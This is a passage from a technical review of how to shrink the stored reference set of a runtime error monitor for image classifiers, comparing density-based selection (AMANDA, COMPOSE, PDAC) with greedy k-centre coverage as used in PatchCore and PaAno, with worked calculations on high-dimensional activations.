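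Ferreira came closer to that in a separate comparison with a sliding-window classifier, which keeps all of the latest batch and nothing older. On the typing data, it misclassified 12.37% of samples, compared with 9.87% for AMANDA with a fixed cut and 32.30% for a classifier that never updated. Most of the improvement therefore came from updating at all. Across the 19 datasets in the results table, AMANDA with a fixed cut had a lower error than the sliding window on 15, the same error on two and a higher error on two. AMANDA can also keep samples from older batches, so its advantage may come partly from those samples and not only from the density filter.

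The version with a dynamic cut did slightly better than the fixed cut on the typing data, with an error of 9.34%, but worse on most datasets. On the electricity data its error was 34.45%, higher than the 29.22% of the classifier that never updated.

### Old samples and guessed labels

In a drifting stream, old samples can be harmful. Fahy and Yang (2023), in *An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency*, give the example of a synthetic stream in which four classes rotate, each gradually moving into space that another used to occupy. A classifier has to forget the old positions to follow them. In Ferreira's results for this stream, a classifier that kept every sample since the start was wrong 78.75% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among four classes. The sliding window and AMANDA with a fixed cut were both wrong 0.02% of the time.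 The improvement came from discarding outdated samples, and filtering the latest batch by density added nothing measurable.

Nothing comparable happens to a monitor's training activations. A training image of a truck produces the same activation vector every time unless the network changes. Retraining the network changes all the vectors at once, so the builder has to record them again. The inputs may drift in operation, but SENA doesn't update its reference set to follow them, so removing old samples can't help it adapt.

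Samples near the edge of a class are also less trustworthy in a stream. The classifier guesses the labels itself, and a wrong guess can affect the labels in later batches. Keeping only samples near the centre limits this risk. SENA doesn't face it, because its training images come with true labels.

The redundancy argument behind AMANDA's dynamic cut does apply to a fixed training set. If thousands of truck vectors are nearly the same, a monitor may need only some of them. But the argument supports thinning out crowded regions, whereas a density filter keeps them and removes the sparse ones.

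### The version that kept every sample

Two years before Ferreira's thesis, Umer and colleagues had removed core support extraction from COMPOSE altogether. Their version, FAST COMPOSE, passes every sample of the latest batch on to the next, with whatever label the classifier gave it. Umer and Polikar (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms*, later compared it with the two earlier versions on 14 synthetic datasets and the typing data:

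| | Alpha-shape | Gaussian mixture | FAST COMPOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over the 15 datasets | 93.5% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, one class surrounding another | 91.0% | 89.7% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy, two rotating gears | 91.0% | 95.8% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy, typing data | 84.3% | 87.2% | 85.9% |
| Running time, synthetic data with 5 features | 2,138 s | 16.0 s | 2.7 s |
| Running time, typing data with 10 features | 31,762 s | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

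The means in the first row are simple averages of the accuracies that Umer and Polikar report. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the three versions. Extraction raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others. FAST COMPOSE was the fastest version on all 15 datasets, although its lead over the mixture version was not statistically significant. On the typing data, the alpha-shape version took almost nine hours, while the other two took a second or two.

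Umer and Polikar explain why extraction made so little difference. When successive batches barely overlap, removing the outer samples hardly moves the centre of each class. Their classifier clusters the new samples and can follow a drifting class by its nearest centre, so keeping the outer samples does little harm. Because this explanation depends on the classifier, the result could differ for a method that compares an input with individual stored samples.

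Ferreira's sliding window and FAST COMPOSE both keep the whole of the latest batch, yet AMANDA usually beat the sliding window, while extraction had no consistent advantage over FAST COMPOSE. The choice of classifier probably explains much of the disagreement. On a stream of four classes that rotate and expand, accuracy was 17% for the sliding window, 30% for AMANDA and 92.5% for FAST COMPOSE. Umer and Polikar had given the clustering step the correct number of clusters, four. When they set it to three or five, COMPOSE's accuracy on this stream fell from 92.3% to 25% or less. The effect of selection is small by comparison, and AMANDA's lead over a method that keeps the whole batch might disappear with a better classifier.

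The density filter also adds running time in a stream. On every dataset in Ferreira's timing table, the sliding window ran faster than either version of AMANDA, because re-estimating the density for each batch took longer than training on the extra samples. The builder of a monitor has to estimate the density only once.

### From ten features to hundreds

A KDE takes little enough computation to be practical for activation vectors. According to Ferreira, the computation is proportional to the number of features and the square of the number of samples. For 5,000 truck vectors of 512 values, that is about 13 billion multiplications, or roughly three forward passes through ResNet-50. It is unclear whether the resulting ranking means much in 512 dimensions, and the stream experiments provide no evidence on this.

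Umer and Polikar did use one dataset of that size. It has 5,412 traffic-camera images of a road junction, each described by 512 features, and the task is to tell whether the junction is busy or empty. They ran only one of the three COMPOSE versions, FAST COMPOSE, which reached about 76% accuracy, much like the other methods. The experiment therefore did not test core extraction in 512 dimensions. Five years after the AMANDA thesis, Fahy and Yang still tested on streams with 2 to 10 features.

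The difficulty comes partly from having more features and partly from the different ways a classifier and a monitor use the stored samples. A classifier only needs an input to be closer to its own class than to any other. Umer and Polikar cite Sarnelle and colleagues, who found that this condition is enough for COMPOSE to follow a class, even when successive batches don't overlap. A monitor compares a distance with a fixed threshold, so an input can be nearest to the right class and still be farther away than the threshold allows.

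Suppose that another class lies around 100 in the ten-value example. A classifier that stores only 13, 15, 16 and 18 still assigns an input at 41 to the correct class, because 41 is much closer to 18 than to 100. SENA's monitor rejected the same input, so losing the group around 40 causes false alarms in the monitor without harming the classifier. AMANDA's accuracy figures measure only how often labels are correct, so they don't measure this kind of loss.

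The stream results show that a classifier can work well with very few stored samples when there are at most ten features, so a 90% cut is worth testing on activation vectors. They don't show that a monitor would still work well after the same cut, or that the densest tenth of the samples is the right tenth to keep.

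## What does "densest" mean in hundreds of dimensions?

Density is probability per unit of volume. In the stream experiments, with two to ten features, a dense region is one where many samples lie close together. In the 512 dimensions of a penultimate layer, however, making a region 10% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by 1.1^512, or about 10^21, so a slight difference in spread can outweigh almost any difference in the number of samples.

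### What the estimate requires

SENA's weights come from a kernel density estimate with Gaussian bumps. For n samples s_1, ..., s_n of d values each, a bandwidth b and bumps of any shape K, the estimate at a point x is

p(x) = 1 / (n b^d) · Σ_j K((x − s_j) / b).

*Fast adaptive kernel density estimator for data streams* (Boedihardjo, Lu and Chen, 2013) states that accuracy depends mainly on the bandwidth and little on the shape of the bump.

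Statisticians usually judge a density estimate by its mean integrated squared error, which is the squared gap between the estimated and true densities, integrated over the whole space and averaged over possible samples. A wide bandwidth b blurs real detail, which adds error that grows as b⁴ for a smooth density. A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample, which adds error that grows as 1/(n b^d) for n points in d dimensions. The bandwidth that minimizes the total error shrinks as n^(−1/(4+d)), and the error then falls as n^(−4/(4+d)).

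Halving the error therefore takes 2.4 times as many samples in one dimension, 11 times as many in ten, and about 7 × 10^38 times as many in 512. SENA needs only the order of the densities. That order can be right even when the estimated values are wrong, but this error rate gives no reason to expect it to be.

The computation is more manageable, especially with a separate reference set for each class, since the number of pairwise distances grows with the square of the number of samples. Pooling the 1.28 million ImageNet vectors gives about 819 billion pairs, while estimating density separately for each of the 1,000 classes gives about 819 million in total. The grid search can reuse the distances for every bandwidth it tries.

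Boedihardjo and colleagues also warn that a single bandwidth can give misleading estimates when the data have several peaks. An adaptive estimate gives wider bumps to samples in sparse regions, but setting those widths requires a first density estimate at every sample. Evaluating one new point then takes on the order of n² operations instead of n. A monitor's builder could store the first estimates, which would only double the work. Their own fast version handles only data with a single feature, so it provides no evidence about activation vectors.

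### Three calculations with a perfect estimate

The examples below are calculations on idealised Gaussian data, not published results. They assume the builder knows the true density, so any problems come from ranking by density, not from estimating it badly.

Suppose that 900 common samples and 100 rare ones form two round Gaussian groups in two dimensions, with equal spread and far apart. The density at the centre of the rare group is one ninth of the density at the centre of the common group. The common group's density falls to that level 2.1 standard deviations from its centre, and 800 of its 900 samples lie within that distance. A builder who keeps the densest samples first therefore adds no rare sample to the reference set until it includes about 80% of all samples. If the builder keeps only 10%, the set contains only common samples within half a standard deviation of their centre.

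If the larger group holds a share p of the samples, the smaller group is included only when the retained share exceeds 2p − 1. With 10% retained, the smaller group needs more than 45% of the samples to be included. It could also be included if its samples were more tightly clustered. In two dimensions, a rare group with a third of the common group's spread would have the same density at its centre.

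Suppose the activations form one group in 512 dimensions, with each coordinate drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The density is highest at the centre, but there is so little volume near it that no sample lies there. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of 512 squared coordinates, so it has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. Samples therefore lie about 22.6 from the centre, nearly all of them between 20.5 and 24.7.

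The densest 10% lie within radius 21.7. Keeping only those pulls the set inward by about 5%, reduces the typical distance between two samples from 32.0 to 30.3, and leaves the directions spread evenly around the centre. The filter hardly changes the geometry, and there is no dense core of the kind a two-dimensional picture suggests. Even so, a sample at radius 21.9 has about nine million times the density of one at 22.6.

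Consider activations that form two Gaussian groups in 512 dimensions, one 10% wider than the other in every direction. The natural logarithm of the density at a typical sample is about 49 lower in the wider group (512 × ln 1.1). Within either group, the log-density has a standard deviation of only 16. Even if the wider group had a thousand times as many samples, that would make up only about 7 of the difference.

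If the tighter group holds a fifth of all samples, more than 99% of a reference set that keeps the densest tenth comes from that group. If it holds only 5%, about nine tenths of its members are kept, and the rest of the set comes from the wider group. The filter therefore favours the tighter group whatever its frequency, whereas in two dimensions it favoured the larger one. Small differences in spread can determine whether the filter keeps a rare mode or removes a common one. Density doesn't show whether a small, tight group consists of valid unusual views or near-identical bad images.

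### When every sample gets the same weight

Computing a KDE also runs into limited numerical precision, because computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. With a bandwidth of 1, a sample's own bump contributes 1 to its sum, and a neighbour at distance 10 adds e^(−50), or 2 × 10^(−22). Even with 5,000 such neighbours, the total rounds to exactly 1. In the single-group example above, the nearest of 5,000 other samples typically lies about 29 away and adds less than e^(−400). All samples then tie, so the "densest 10%" are just the ones the sorting routine returns first.

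The ties persist unless the bandwidth grows, and a grid search won't necessarily make it grow enough. One common criterion picks the bandwidth that gives held-out samples the highest likelihood. In high dimension, the nearest neighbour supplies most of a held-out sample's estimated density, whose logarithm is then roughly

−d ln b − D² / 2b² + constant,

where D is the typical distance to the nearest neighbour. This is largest at b = D/√d. At that bandwidth the neighbour adds e^(−d/2), which is a harmless e^(−5) in ten dimensions but e^(−256) in 512. Only samples with a neighbour closer than about 0.38 D rise above the tie, so near-duplicates would come first and the order of the rest would be arbitrary. Rescaling the activations doesn't help, because the chosen bandwidth changes in step. Since Ferreira and colleagues don't specify their search criterion, nobody can tell whether this happened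 in SENA.

Leaving out each sample's own bump and working with logarithms avoids the ties, but the ranking still depends on the bandwidth b. The ranking approaches one by distance to the nearest neighbour as b shrinks. As b grows, each bump flattens to 1 − ‖s − s_j‖²/2b², and the sum ranks samples by how close they lie to the class mean.

In the ten-value class from the SENA example, changing the bandwidth changes which four samples have the highest weights. At a bandwidth of 3, they are 13, 15, 16 and 18. With a very narrow bandwidth, they are 15, 16, 40 and 41, so two of the four are from the smaller group. With a very wide bandwidth, they are 18, 22, 40 and 41, the values nearest the mean of 28.8, although few samples lie near that mean.

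### How many dimensions do activations use?

The 512-dimensional examples assume that all 512 values vary equally and independently. The Gaussian shape is plausible. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plots single penultimate features on ImageNet and describes those of a ResNet-50 as resembling the positive part of a Gaussian. But plots of single features don't show whether the features vary together, and in trained networks they do. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) notes that the last layer's features are nearly rank-deficient in many modern networks, meaning that they barely vary in many directions.

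A common way to count the directions that matter is the participation ratio. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the ratio is

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

The participation ratio (PR) equals 512 if the variance is split equally among 512 directions, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. For Gaussian data, the squared distance from the mean has a relative standard deviation of √(2/PR). This is 6% when PR is 512, which produces the thin shell in the second example, but 50% when PR is 8.

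*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) reports ratios between about 7 and 8 in a ten-class network, with most of the activation energy in 7 to 12 directions. These results may not hold for SENA, which ranks samples within one class. They cover all ten classes together, and ten class means alone can span nine directions.

How widely the activations of a class spread depends on training. In the limit known as neural collapse, all activation vectors of a class coincide, so a density filter cannot rank them. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training rarely reaches this limit, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also finds that collapse may not occur. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) found that networks with nearly identical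 accuracy differed in the effective dimension of their classes, and that lower values predicted worse transfer to new classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that aggressive regularisation compressed the feature space. A builder therefore has to measure the spread for the specific network being monitored.

Other researchers estimate an intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface the data lie on. The TwoNN method compares each sample's distances to its first and second nearest neighbours. The two distances become nearly equal when the dimension is high. *Twins* (2026) used TwoNN and obtained an intrinsic dimension of about 15 for the 768-value features of SigLIP, an image encoder. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) cites nearest-neighbour estimates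 of at most about 40 for the images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

These figures are probably too low. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested such estimators on data of known dimension and found that they underestimate it, and that the error grows with the true dimension. They also proved that the true dimension can't increase from layer to layer in most standard networks, yet the estimates increase in early layers, even for single ImageNet classes in a ResNet-34. They found that the estimates rise and fall with how evenly the variance is spread across directions. An estimate of 15 is therefore better evidence that the variance is concentrated in relatively few directions than that the activations lie on a 15-dimensional surface.

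Repeating the earlier calculations for round Gaussian groups of other dimensions shows how much depends on the answer:

| Dimensions | Typical distance from centre | Densest 10% lie within | Log-density gap for a group 10% wider | Spread of log-density within a group | Width ratio that offsets a ninefold difference in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.21 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
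| 15 | 3.81 | 2.92 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.16 |
| 40 | 6.29 | 5.39 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.06 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 48.8 | 16.0 | 1.004 |

If a class effectively varies in 10 to 40 dimensions, its densest tenth lies 14% to 28% closer to the centre, and both frequency and spread affect which groups remain after filtering. In that case, the second example understates the effect of filtering. Tied weights are still a problem, because the likelihood criterion depends on the number of values in each vector, including those that hardly vary.

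### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to scale every activation vector to length 1 before estimating its density. Sun and colleagues do this for their nearest-neighbour score, as does *COMBOOD* (2026), another detector that uses penultimate activations. Scaling keeps differences in length from being mistaken for differences in density, but it also hides any unusual length. Scaled vectors are at most 2 apart, so a bandwidth of 1 no longer produces ties. But that bandwidth is wide for these distances, so ranking by density is close to ranking by similarity to the class mean. Scaling also removes only one of the 512 dimensions.

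The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, r_k, can replace the KDE. The density estimate is then proportional to k/(n r_k^d), so the samples with the smallest r_k have the highest estimated density. This method needs no bandwidth and avoids tiny exponentials, but it still requires the distances between samples or a search index.

The value of k sets the size of the smallest group that can count as dense. In the ten-value class, the method keeps 15, 16, 40 and 41 with k = 1. With k = 3 it keeps 13, 15, 16 and 18, because the third neighbour of each member of the group of three is in the other group. The method still favours tight groups, since distances in a group that is 10% wider are 10% longer.

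Projection reduces the number of dimensions before the estimate. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PDAC*, short for Probability Density-Aware Coreset, combine it with a Gaussian mixture. They select data for continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and rehearses stored samples of the old ones so as not to forget them. For each class, PDAC works as follows:

1. It computes the covariance of the class's penultimate activation vectors and projects them onto the ten directions of greatest variance.
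2. It fits a mixture of seven Gaussians to the projected vectors in 20 rounds of adjustment.
3. It multiplies each sample's density under the mixture by the frequency of its class.
4. It draws samples at random, with probabilities proportional to the result.

A mixture would be hard to fit without the projection. Seven Gaussians with full covariances have about 920,000 free parameters in 512 dimensions, but only 461 in ten. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to determine even one full covariance in 512 dimensions.

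Gao and colleagues tested four projection sizes with 500 stored samples. On CIFAR-10, final accuracy was 63.6% with 5 dimensions, 64.7% with 10, 63.0% with 15 and 61.0% with 20. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, at 21.3%, 21.9%, 21.3% and 20.5%. They attribute the drop at 20 dimensions to sparse data, which makes the density estimate worse. The differences between 5, 10 and 15 are small for averages of three runs, and the experiment measured accuracy after rehearsal, not error detection. Still, the drop at 20 is some reason to doubt a density estimate made directly in 512 dimensions.

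The density step takes little time. Selection on CIFAR-10 took 24 seconds in total, compared with about 22 for a method that only ranks samples by the network's confidence.

PDAC also differs from SENA because it draws samples at random, while SENA takes the top of the ranking. In the first example above, with 900 common and 100 rare samples, drawing in proportion to the true density would give the rare group about 1.2% of the places. That is far below its 10% share, but SENA's rule gives it none. In 512 dimensions this advantage would disappear, because densities differ so much that a few samples would take nearly all the draws.

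Projection can also lose the rare modes. A group with 1% of a class's samples, displaced by five standard deviations, increases the variance in the direction of displacement by only about a quarter. If that direction isn't among the ten that PDAC keeps, the group merges with the common samples, and its members are kept or dropped by chance. *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution* (2025) uses random projections to build a small subspace that suffices for classification. A monitor needs more than this subspace, because a direction that doesn't help separate the known classes may still distinguish an unfamiliar input.

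None of these remedies alone stops a density ranking from favouring some groups over others. A builder who fits a mixture could prevent this by ranking samples within each Gaussian and giving each Gaussian places in proportion to its number of samples. In the first example, a set of 100 would then hold 90 common samples and 10 rare ones. The set would no longer be the densest tenth, because some of the rare samples would have a lower density than hundreds of the common samples left out.

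## Should the set cover the whole training region rather than its dense core?

The main alternative to ranking by density is to ensure that no training activation vector lies far from a stored one. The coverage radius of a reference set R is the largest distance from any vector in the full set S to its nearest vector in R:

r(R) = max_{s ∈ S} min_{c ∈ R} ‖s − c‖.

In k-centre selection, the builder chooses k vectors so that this radius is as small as possible. This requires no density estimate, and a distant group of valid activations counts as much with ten members as with ten thousand. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A greedy method gives an approximate answer:

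1. Choose any training vector as the first member of R.
2. For every training vector, record the distance to its nearest member of R.
3. Add the vector with the largest recorded distance to R, and update the other distances.
4. Repeat step 3 until R has k members. The largest distance still on record is the coverage radius.

Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1985 that this radius is at most twice the smallest possible one. If the method stops with radius r, some vector p lies at distance r from its nearest member of R. The method always adds the farthest vector, and the recorded distances never increase, so each added vector was at least r from all earlier members. The k members and p are therefore k + 1 vectors that are all at least r apart. Let r* be the radius of the best possible set of k centres. Two of the k + 1 vectors must share a centre in that set. Each lies within r* of that centre, so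 they lie within 2r* of each other, and therefore r ≤ 2r*.

Adding a vector to the set takes one distance calculation per training vector, so choosing k of n vectors with d values each takes about nkd multiplications. For 500 of the 5,000 truck vectors, that is 1.3 billion, a tenth of what SENA's density estimate requires. For a tenth of the pooled ImageNet vectors from ResNet-50, it is about 3.4 × 10^14, or about 7% of the computation needed to run the 1.28 million images through the network to get the vectors. However, the vectors have to be chosen one at a time, because each choice depends on the previous ones.

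*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese, 2018) uses k-centre selection to choose which unlabelled images people should label for training a neural network.

A class with the activation values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how the rule differs from a density filter. If the greedy method starts from 0 and may keep two values, it adds 10, the value farthest from 0.

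| Stored pair | Coverage radius | Average distance from the five values to the nearest stored one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 (greedy) | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1 and 2 (densest) | 8 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 10 (best possible radius) | 2 | 0.8 |

The greedy pair represents the value at 10 exactly but does worse on the common values. Over 0, 1, 2 and 3 alone, the average distance is 1.5 for the greedy pair and 0.5 for the densest pair. The greedy method can also fill places in the set with outliers. In the ten-value class from the SENA example, a greedy selection that starts from 10 picks the isolated sample at 70 next.

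### Why coverage suits a nearest-neighbour score

Suppose that a monitor's score q(h, R) is the distance from an input's activation vector h to the nearest stored vector. Let s be the vector in the full set nearest to h. The reduced set contains some vector c within r of s, so by the triangle inequality

‖h − c‖ ≤ ‖h − s‖ + ‖s − c‖ ≤ q(h, S) + r.

The nearest vector in R is at least as close as c, and removing vectors can't bring the nearest one closer. Therefore

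q(h, S) ≤ q(h, R) ≤ q(h, S) + r.

This holds for every input, including kinds nobody anticipated. If the builder keeps the full set's threshold α, the reduced monitor rejects everything the full one rejects, so it misses no additional errors. It can raise new false alarms only on inputs whose full-set distance is above α − r and at most α. If the builder raises the threshold to α + r, the reduced monitor accepts everything the full one accepts, and any new misses have a full-set distance between α and α + r. In both cases, the probability that the two monitors disagree is at most the share of inputs whose full-set distance falls in the corresponding range of width r.

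In the five-value class with a threshold of 2, the monitor accepts an input at 9 if it uses the full set or the greedy pair, because both give a distance of 1. If it uses the densest pair, the distance is 7 and the monitor rejects the input.

The bound applies only to the distance to the nearest vector. If selection replaces 50 close vectors with one, the distance to the 50th nearest stored vector may increase by much more than r.

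The bound is also informative only when r is small compared with the distances that the monitor measures. In the idealised class of 5,000 Gaussian vectors in 512 dimensions, each vector's nearest neighbour is about 29 away, so any subset that leaves out most of the vectors has a coverage radius of at least about 29. The bound then allows a typical score to double, but keeping a random tenth of the vectors raises a typical new input's nearest distance only from about 28.8 to 29.4. When the vectors are this evenly spread, the bound is nearly useless and the choice of subset hardly matters. Coverage can help more when many vectors are near-duplicates and a few lie apart from the rest, because a small set can then have a small radius.

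### How PatchCore builds and uses its memory bank

Images of factory products have many near-duplicates. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, used greedy k-centre selection in PatchCore, a system that learns from images of flawless products and then looks for defects. They tested it mainly on MVTec AD, a standard collection with ten kinds of object, such as screws and pills, and five textures, such as leather. It has 3,629 training images, all flawless, and 1,725 test images. PatchCore builds a separate memory bank for each of the 15 categories, in four steps:

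1. A WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and never on the products, processes each training image. PatchCore reads the outputs of its second and third blocks. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the second block produces a grid of 28 × 28 positions, each with a list of values that describes the surrounding patch of the image.
2. PatchCore averages the values at each position with those of its immediate neighbours in a 3 × 3 square. It stretches the third block's coarser grid to 28 × 28 and combines the two, which gives 784 patch vectors per image.
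3. It pools the patch vectors of all the images, whatever their position. An average category has 242 training images and thus about 190,000 patch vectors.
4. It reduces this pool with the greedy method.

Roth and colleagues chose the middle blocks because the last layers lose local detail and are biased towards the classes in ImageNet. SENA uses the penultimate layer instead.

Selecting 1% of 190,000 vectors takes about 360 million distance calculations, and selecting 10% takes ten times as many. To save time, PatchCore first multiplies each vector by a random matrix to reduce its number of dimensions. According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss theorem, this roughly preserves the distances between vectors if enough dimensions remain. The greedy method runs on the reduced vectors, but the memory bank stores the original ones. If the projection changes every distance by at most 10%, the guaranteed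 factor of 2 rises to 2 × 1.1/0.9, or about 2.4.

To check a new image, PatchCore measures the distance from each of the image's 784 patches to the nearest stored vector and takes the largest distance, s*, so a single abnormal patch is enough to give the image a high score. The bound also applies to s*, because if no patch distance rises by more than r, the largest can't either.

PatchCore then adjusts s* according to how isolated the nearest stored vector is. Let t be the patch with the largest distance, and let N contain its nearest stored vector and that vector's closest neighbours in the bank. The final score is

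s = (1 − exp(s*) / Σ_{m ∈ N} exp(‖t − m‖)) · s*.

Suppose s* is 2 and N has three members. The score is 1.33 if all three are at distance 2 from t, and 1.95 if one is at distance 2 and the other two are at distance 5. The adjustment thus treats a match with an isolated training patch as weaker evidence that the new patch is normal.

Greedy selection may make this signal less clear, since it spreads out the stored vectors and makes even common patches look isolated. In *Optimizing PatchCore for Few/many-shot Anomaly Detection*, Santos, Tran and Rippel (2023) dropped the adjustment and used only the nearest distance. They noticed a small improvement but didn't test it systematically.

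### What PatchCore lost at 25%, 10% and 1%

The results below are averages over the 15 categories of MVTec AD. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen flawless one. Pixel AUROC is the same probability for defective and normal pixels. Roth and colleagues did not report every measure at every size.

| Retained share | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC | Misclassified images, of 1,725 | Time per image |
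|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.1% | 98.0% | – | 0.60 s |
| 25% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 42 | – |
| 10% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 47 | 0.22 s |
| 1% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 49 | 0.17 s |

Discarding 99% of the bank lowered image AUROC by 0.1 points and made checking 3.5 times as fast. The times include the network's forward pass, and they fit a fixed time of about 0.18 seconds plus about 0.42 seconds for searching the full bank. Discarding the first 90% saved most of the time, because searching the remaining 10% takes little.

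The counts of misclassified images are best cases, because Roth and colleagues set the threshold using the test labels. A factory that has only flawless images can't set it this way.

The averages also don't show that some categories got worse while others improved. When the set shrank from 25% to 1%, image AUROC fell from 98.1% to 96.4% for screws but rose from 98.7% to 99.4% for tiles. For transistors, pixel AUROC fell from 96.3% to 94.9%. However, Roth and colleagues repeated the comparison with five feature extractors, and going from 10% to 1% never changed average image AUROC by more than 0.3 points.

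A smaller bank also leaves time to compute better features. With 1% of the bank retained, Roth and colleagues combined three networks at a higher image resolution, which raised AUROC to 99.6% and still took less time than the standard version with 10% retained. Using approximate nearest-neighbour search over the full bank instead lowered AUROC to 98.0% and was still slower than exact search over 1%.

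Roth and colleagues compared greedy selection with random selection and with a learned set of representative vectors. They report that the greedy bank did best, and that at some sizes between about 10% and 50% of the full bank, it slightly outperformed the full bank. They show the comparison as curves and don't state the size of the advantage. In a two-dimensional illustration with several clusters, the greedy subset reaches clusters that the random subset misses entirely.

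They also tried a simpler method, thinning the grid. Keeping every second position in each direction left a quarter of the patches and gave an AUROC of 97.6%, compared with 99.1% for a quarter chosen greedily. This comparison overstates the advantage of greedy selection, because with the coarser grid they also checked fewer patches of the test image.

Redundancy explains much of the success at 1%. Scoring the test images used fewer than 30% of the vectors in the full bank, but nearly 95% of those in the greedily selected 1%. Most of the full bank therefore took up memory and search time without affecting any score.

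A small bank still works better when it is chosen from a large, varied pool. When Roth and colleagues gave PatchCore only ten training images and kept 25% of the vectors, the bank held about 1,960 vectors and AUROC was 93.8%. Keeping 1% of the vectors from all 242 images produced a bank of about the same size, 1,900 vectors, and AUROC was 99.0%.

Santos and colleagues studied the reduction with one, five or ten training images and eight altered copies of each, such as blurred or brightened ones. Their score combines image and pixel performance over the three settings. On MVTec AD, it was 68.2 with every vector stored and 68.1 with 3,136. On VisA, another collection of product images, the two figures were 55.0 and 54.9. With ten training images, 3,136 vectors are just over 1% of the total. Greedy banks of 12,544 and 25,088 vectors did no better than the full one. Santos and colleagues conclude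 that greedy reduction neither helps nor harms detection. They didn't test a random subset, so their results support using a small bank but don't show that greedy selection is the best way to choose it.

### Detectors after PatchCore

Later work on image defects has changed the features more than the selection rule. *ToCoAD* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the feature extractor on normal images and artificial defects, because a network trained on ImageNet may not separate normal from defective products well. It kept PatchCore's greedy reduction and adjusted nearest-neighbour score. ToCoAD reached an image AUROC of 99.1% on MVTec AD, no higher than PatchCore without fine-tuning, and 95.35% on VisA, which Santos and colleagues consider harder. Scores on MVTec AD are so close to 100% that they can hardly show whether one selection rule is better than another.

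PatchCore's selection step needs all the patch vectors in memory at once, which becomes a problem with many images or high resolutions. *Domain-independent detection of known anomalies* (Bühler, Fehrenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that selects in one pass over the data. It loads one image at a time, adds a fixed share of that image's patches to the bank, and discards the rest. It picks the patches greedily, always taking the one farthest from everything already in the bank. On MVTec AD, this version and the standard one both reached an average AUROC of 98.7%.

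The one-pass method loses the factor-two guarantee. An image full of new patterns gets the same number of places in the bank as one that repeats what the bank already holds, and the method can't return to discarded patches. Bühler and colleagues suggest letting the number of places depend on how different the new image is, but didn't test this.

The method also needs a change before it can work for a classifier's monitor. It rounds the number of vectors it keeps from each image up to a whole number, and an image contributes only one penultimate-layer vector, so it would keep every vector. Bühler and colleagues describe a batch version that avoids this problem. From each batch of 100 truck vectors, for example, a builder could keep the ten that add most to the coverage.

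### Storing k-means centres instead

*PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) keeps PatchCore's memory bank but replaces the greedy reduction with k-means clustering. It looks for anomalies in time series, such as readings from industrial sensors. It cuts the normal training series into overlapping windows of 96 time steps, and a small network turns each window into a vector of 64 numbers. K-means groups these vectors by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors. PaAno stores the training vector nearest to each centre, and by default it keeps 10% of the windows. It scores a new window by its average cosine distance to the three nearest stored vectors.

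K-means reduces the sum of squared distances to the centres, whereas k-centre selection reduces the largest distance. In the five-value class, k-means with two clusters groups 0, 1, 2 and 3 together and leaves 10 on its own. The stored values are 10 and either 1 or 2, which gives a coverage radius of 2, the smallest possible.

The result changes if 0, 1, 2 and 3 each occur 100 times and 10 occurs once. The smallest sum of squares now comes from grouping 0 with 1, and 2 and 3 with 10. The second centre is at 2.54, the nearest actual value is 3, and 10 is left 7 away from any stored value. Greedy k-centre selection from 0 still keeps 0 and 10, because the number of copies doesn't affect it. K-means is a compromise between coverage and frequency. It can keep a rare group only if the group is so large or distant that separating it reduces the sum of squares more than dividing the common data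 further would. K-means also takes more computation, since one round of assigning vectors to centres needs about as many distance calculations as the whole greedy selection.

PaAno shows that a detector with a memory bank can still compete in 2026. Park and Kang compared it with other methods, including several large pretrained models, on TSB-AD, a benchmark with 350 single-variable and 180 multivariable evaluation series. Their main measure runs from 0 to 1, combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and tolerates slightly early or late alarms. PaAno scored 0.53 on the single-variable series and 0.43 on the multivariable series, while the next best methods scored 0.42 and 0.40.

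The bank's size barely affected the scores, which were 0.529 and 0.425 with 1% of the windows stored and 0.533 and 0.428 with 20%. Park and Kang didn't compare k-means with greedy or random selection, so PaAno's lead is little evidence for preferring one rule over another. PaAno trains its own network to place similar windows close together, which probably makes the bank easier to shrink. Because PaAno works on time series, its use of k-means doesn't show whether image detectors have moved away from greedy selection.

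### From defects to a classifier's mistakes

The evidence for coverage from PatchCore and PaAno applies only partly to monitoring a classifier. Both methods look for departures from one kind of normal data, such as flawless screws or the ordinary readings of one machine, while a classifier's monitor has to determine whether the network has assigned the right class to a varied scene.

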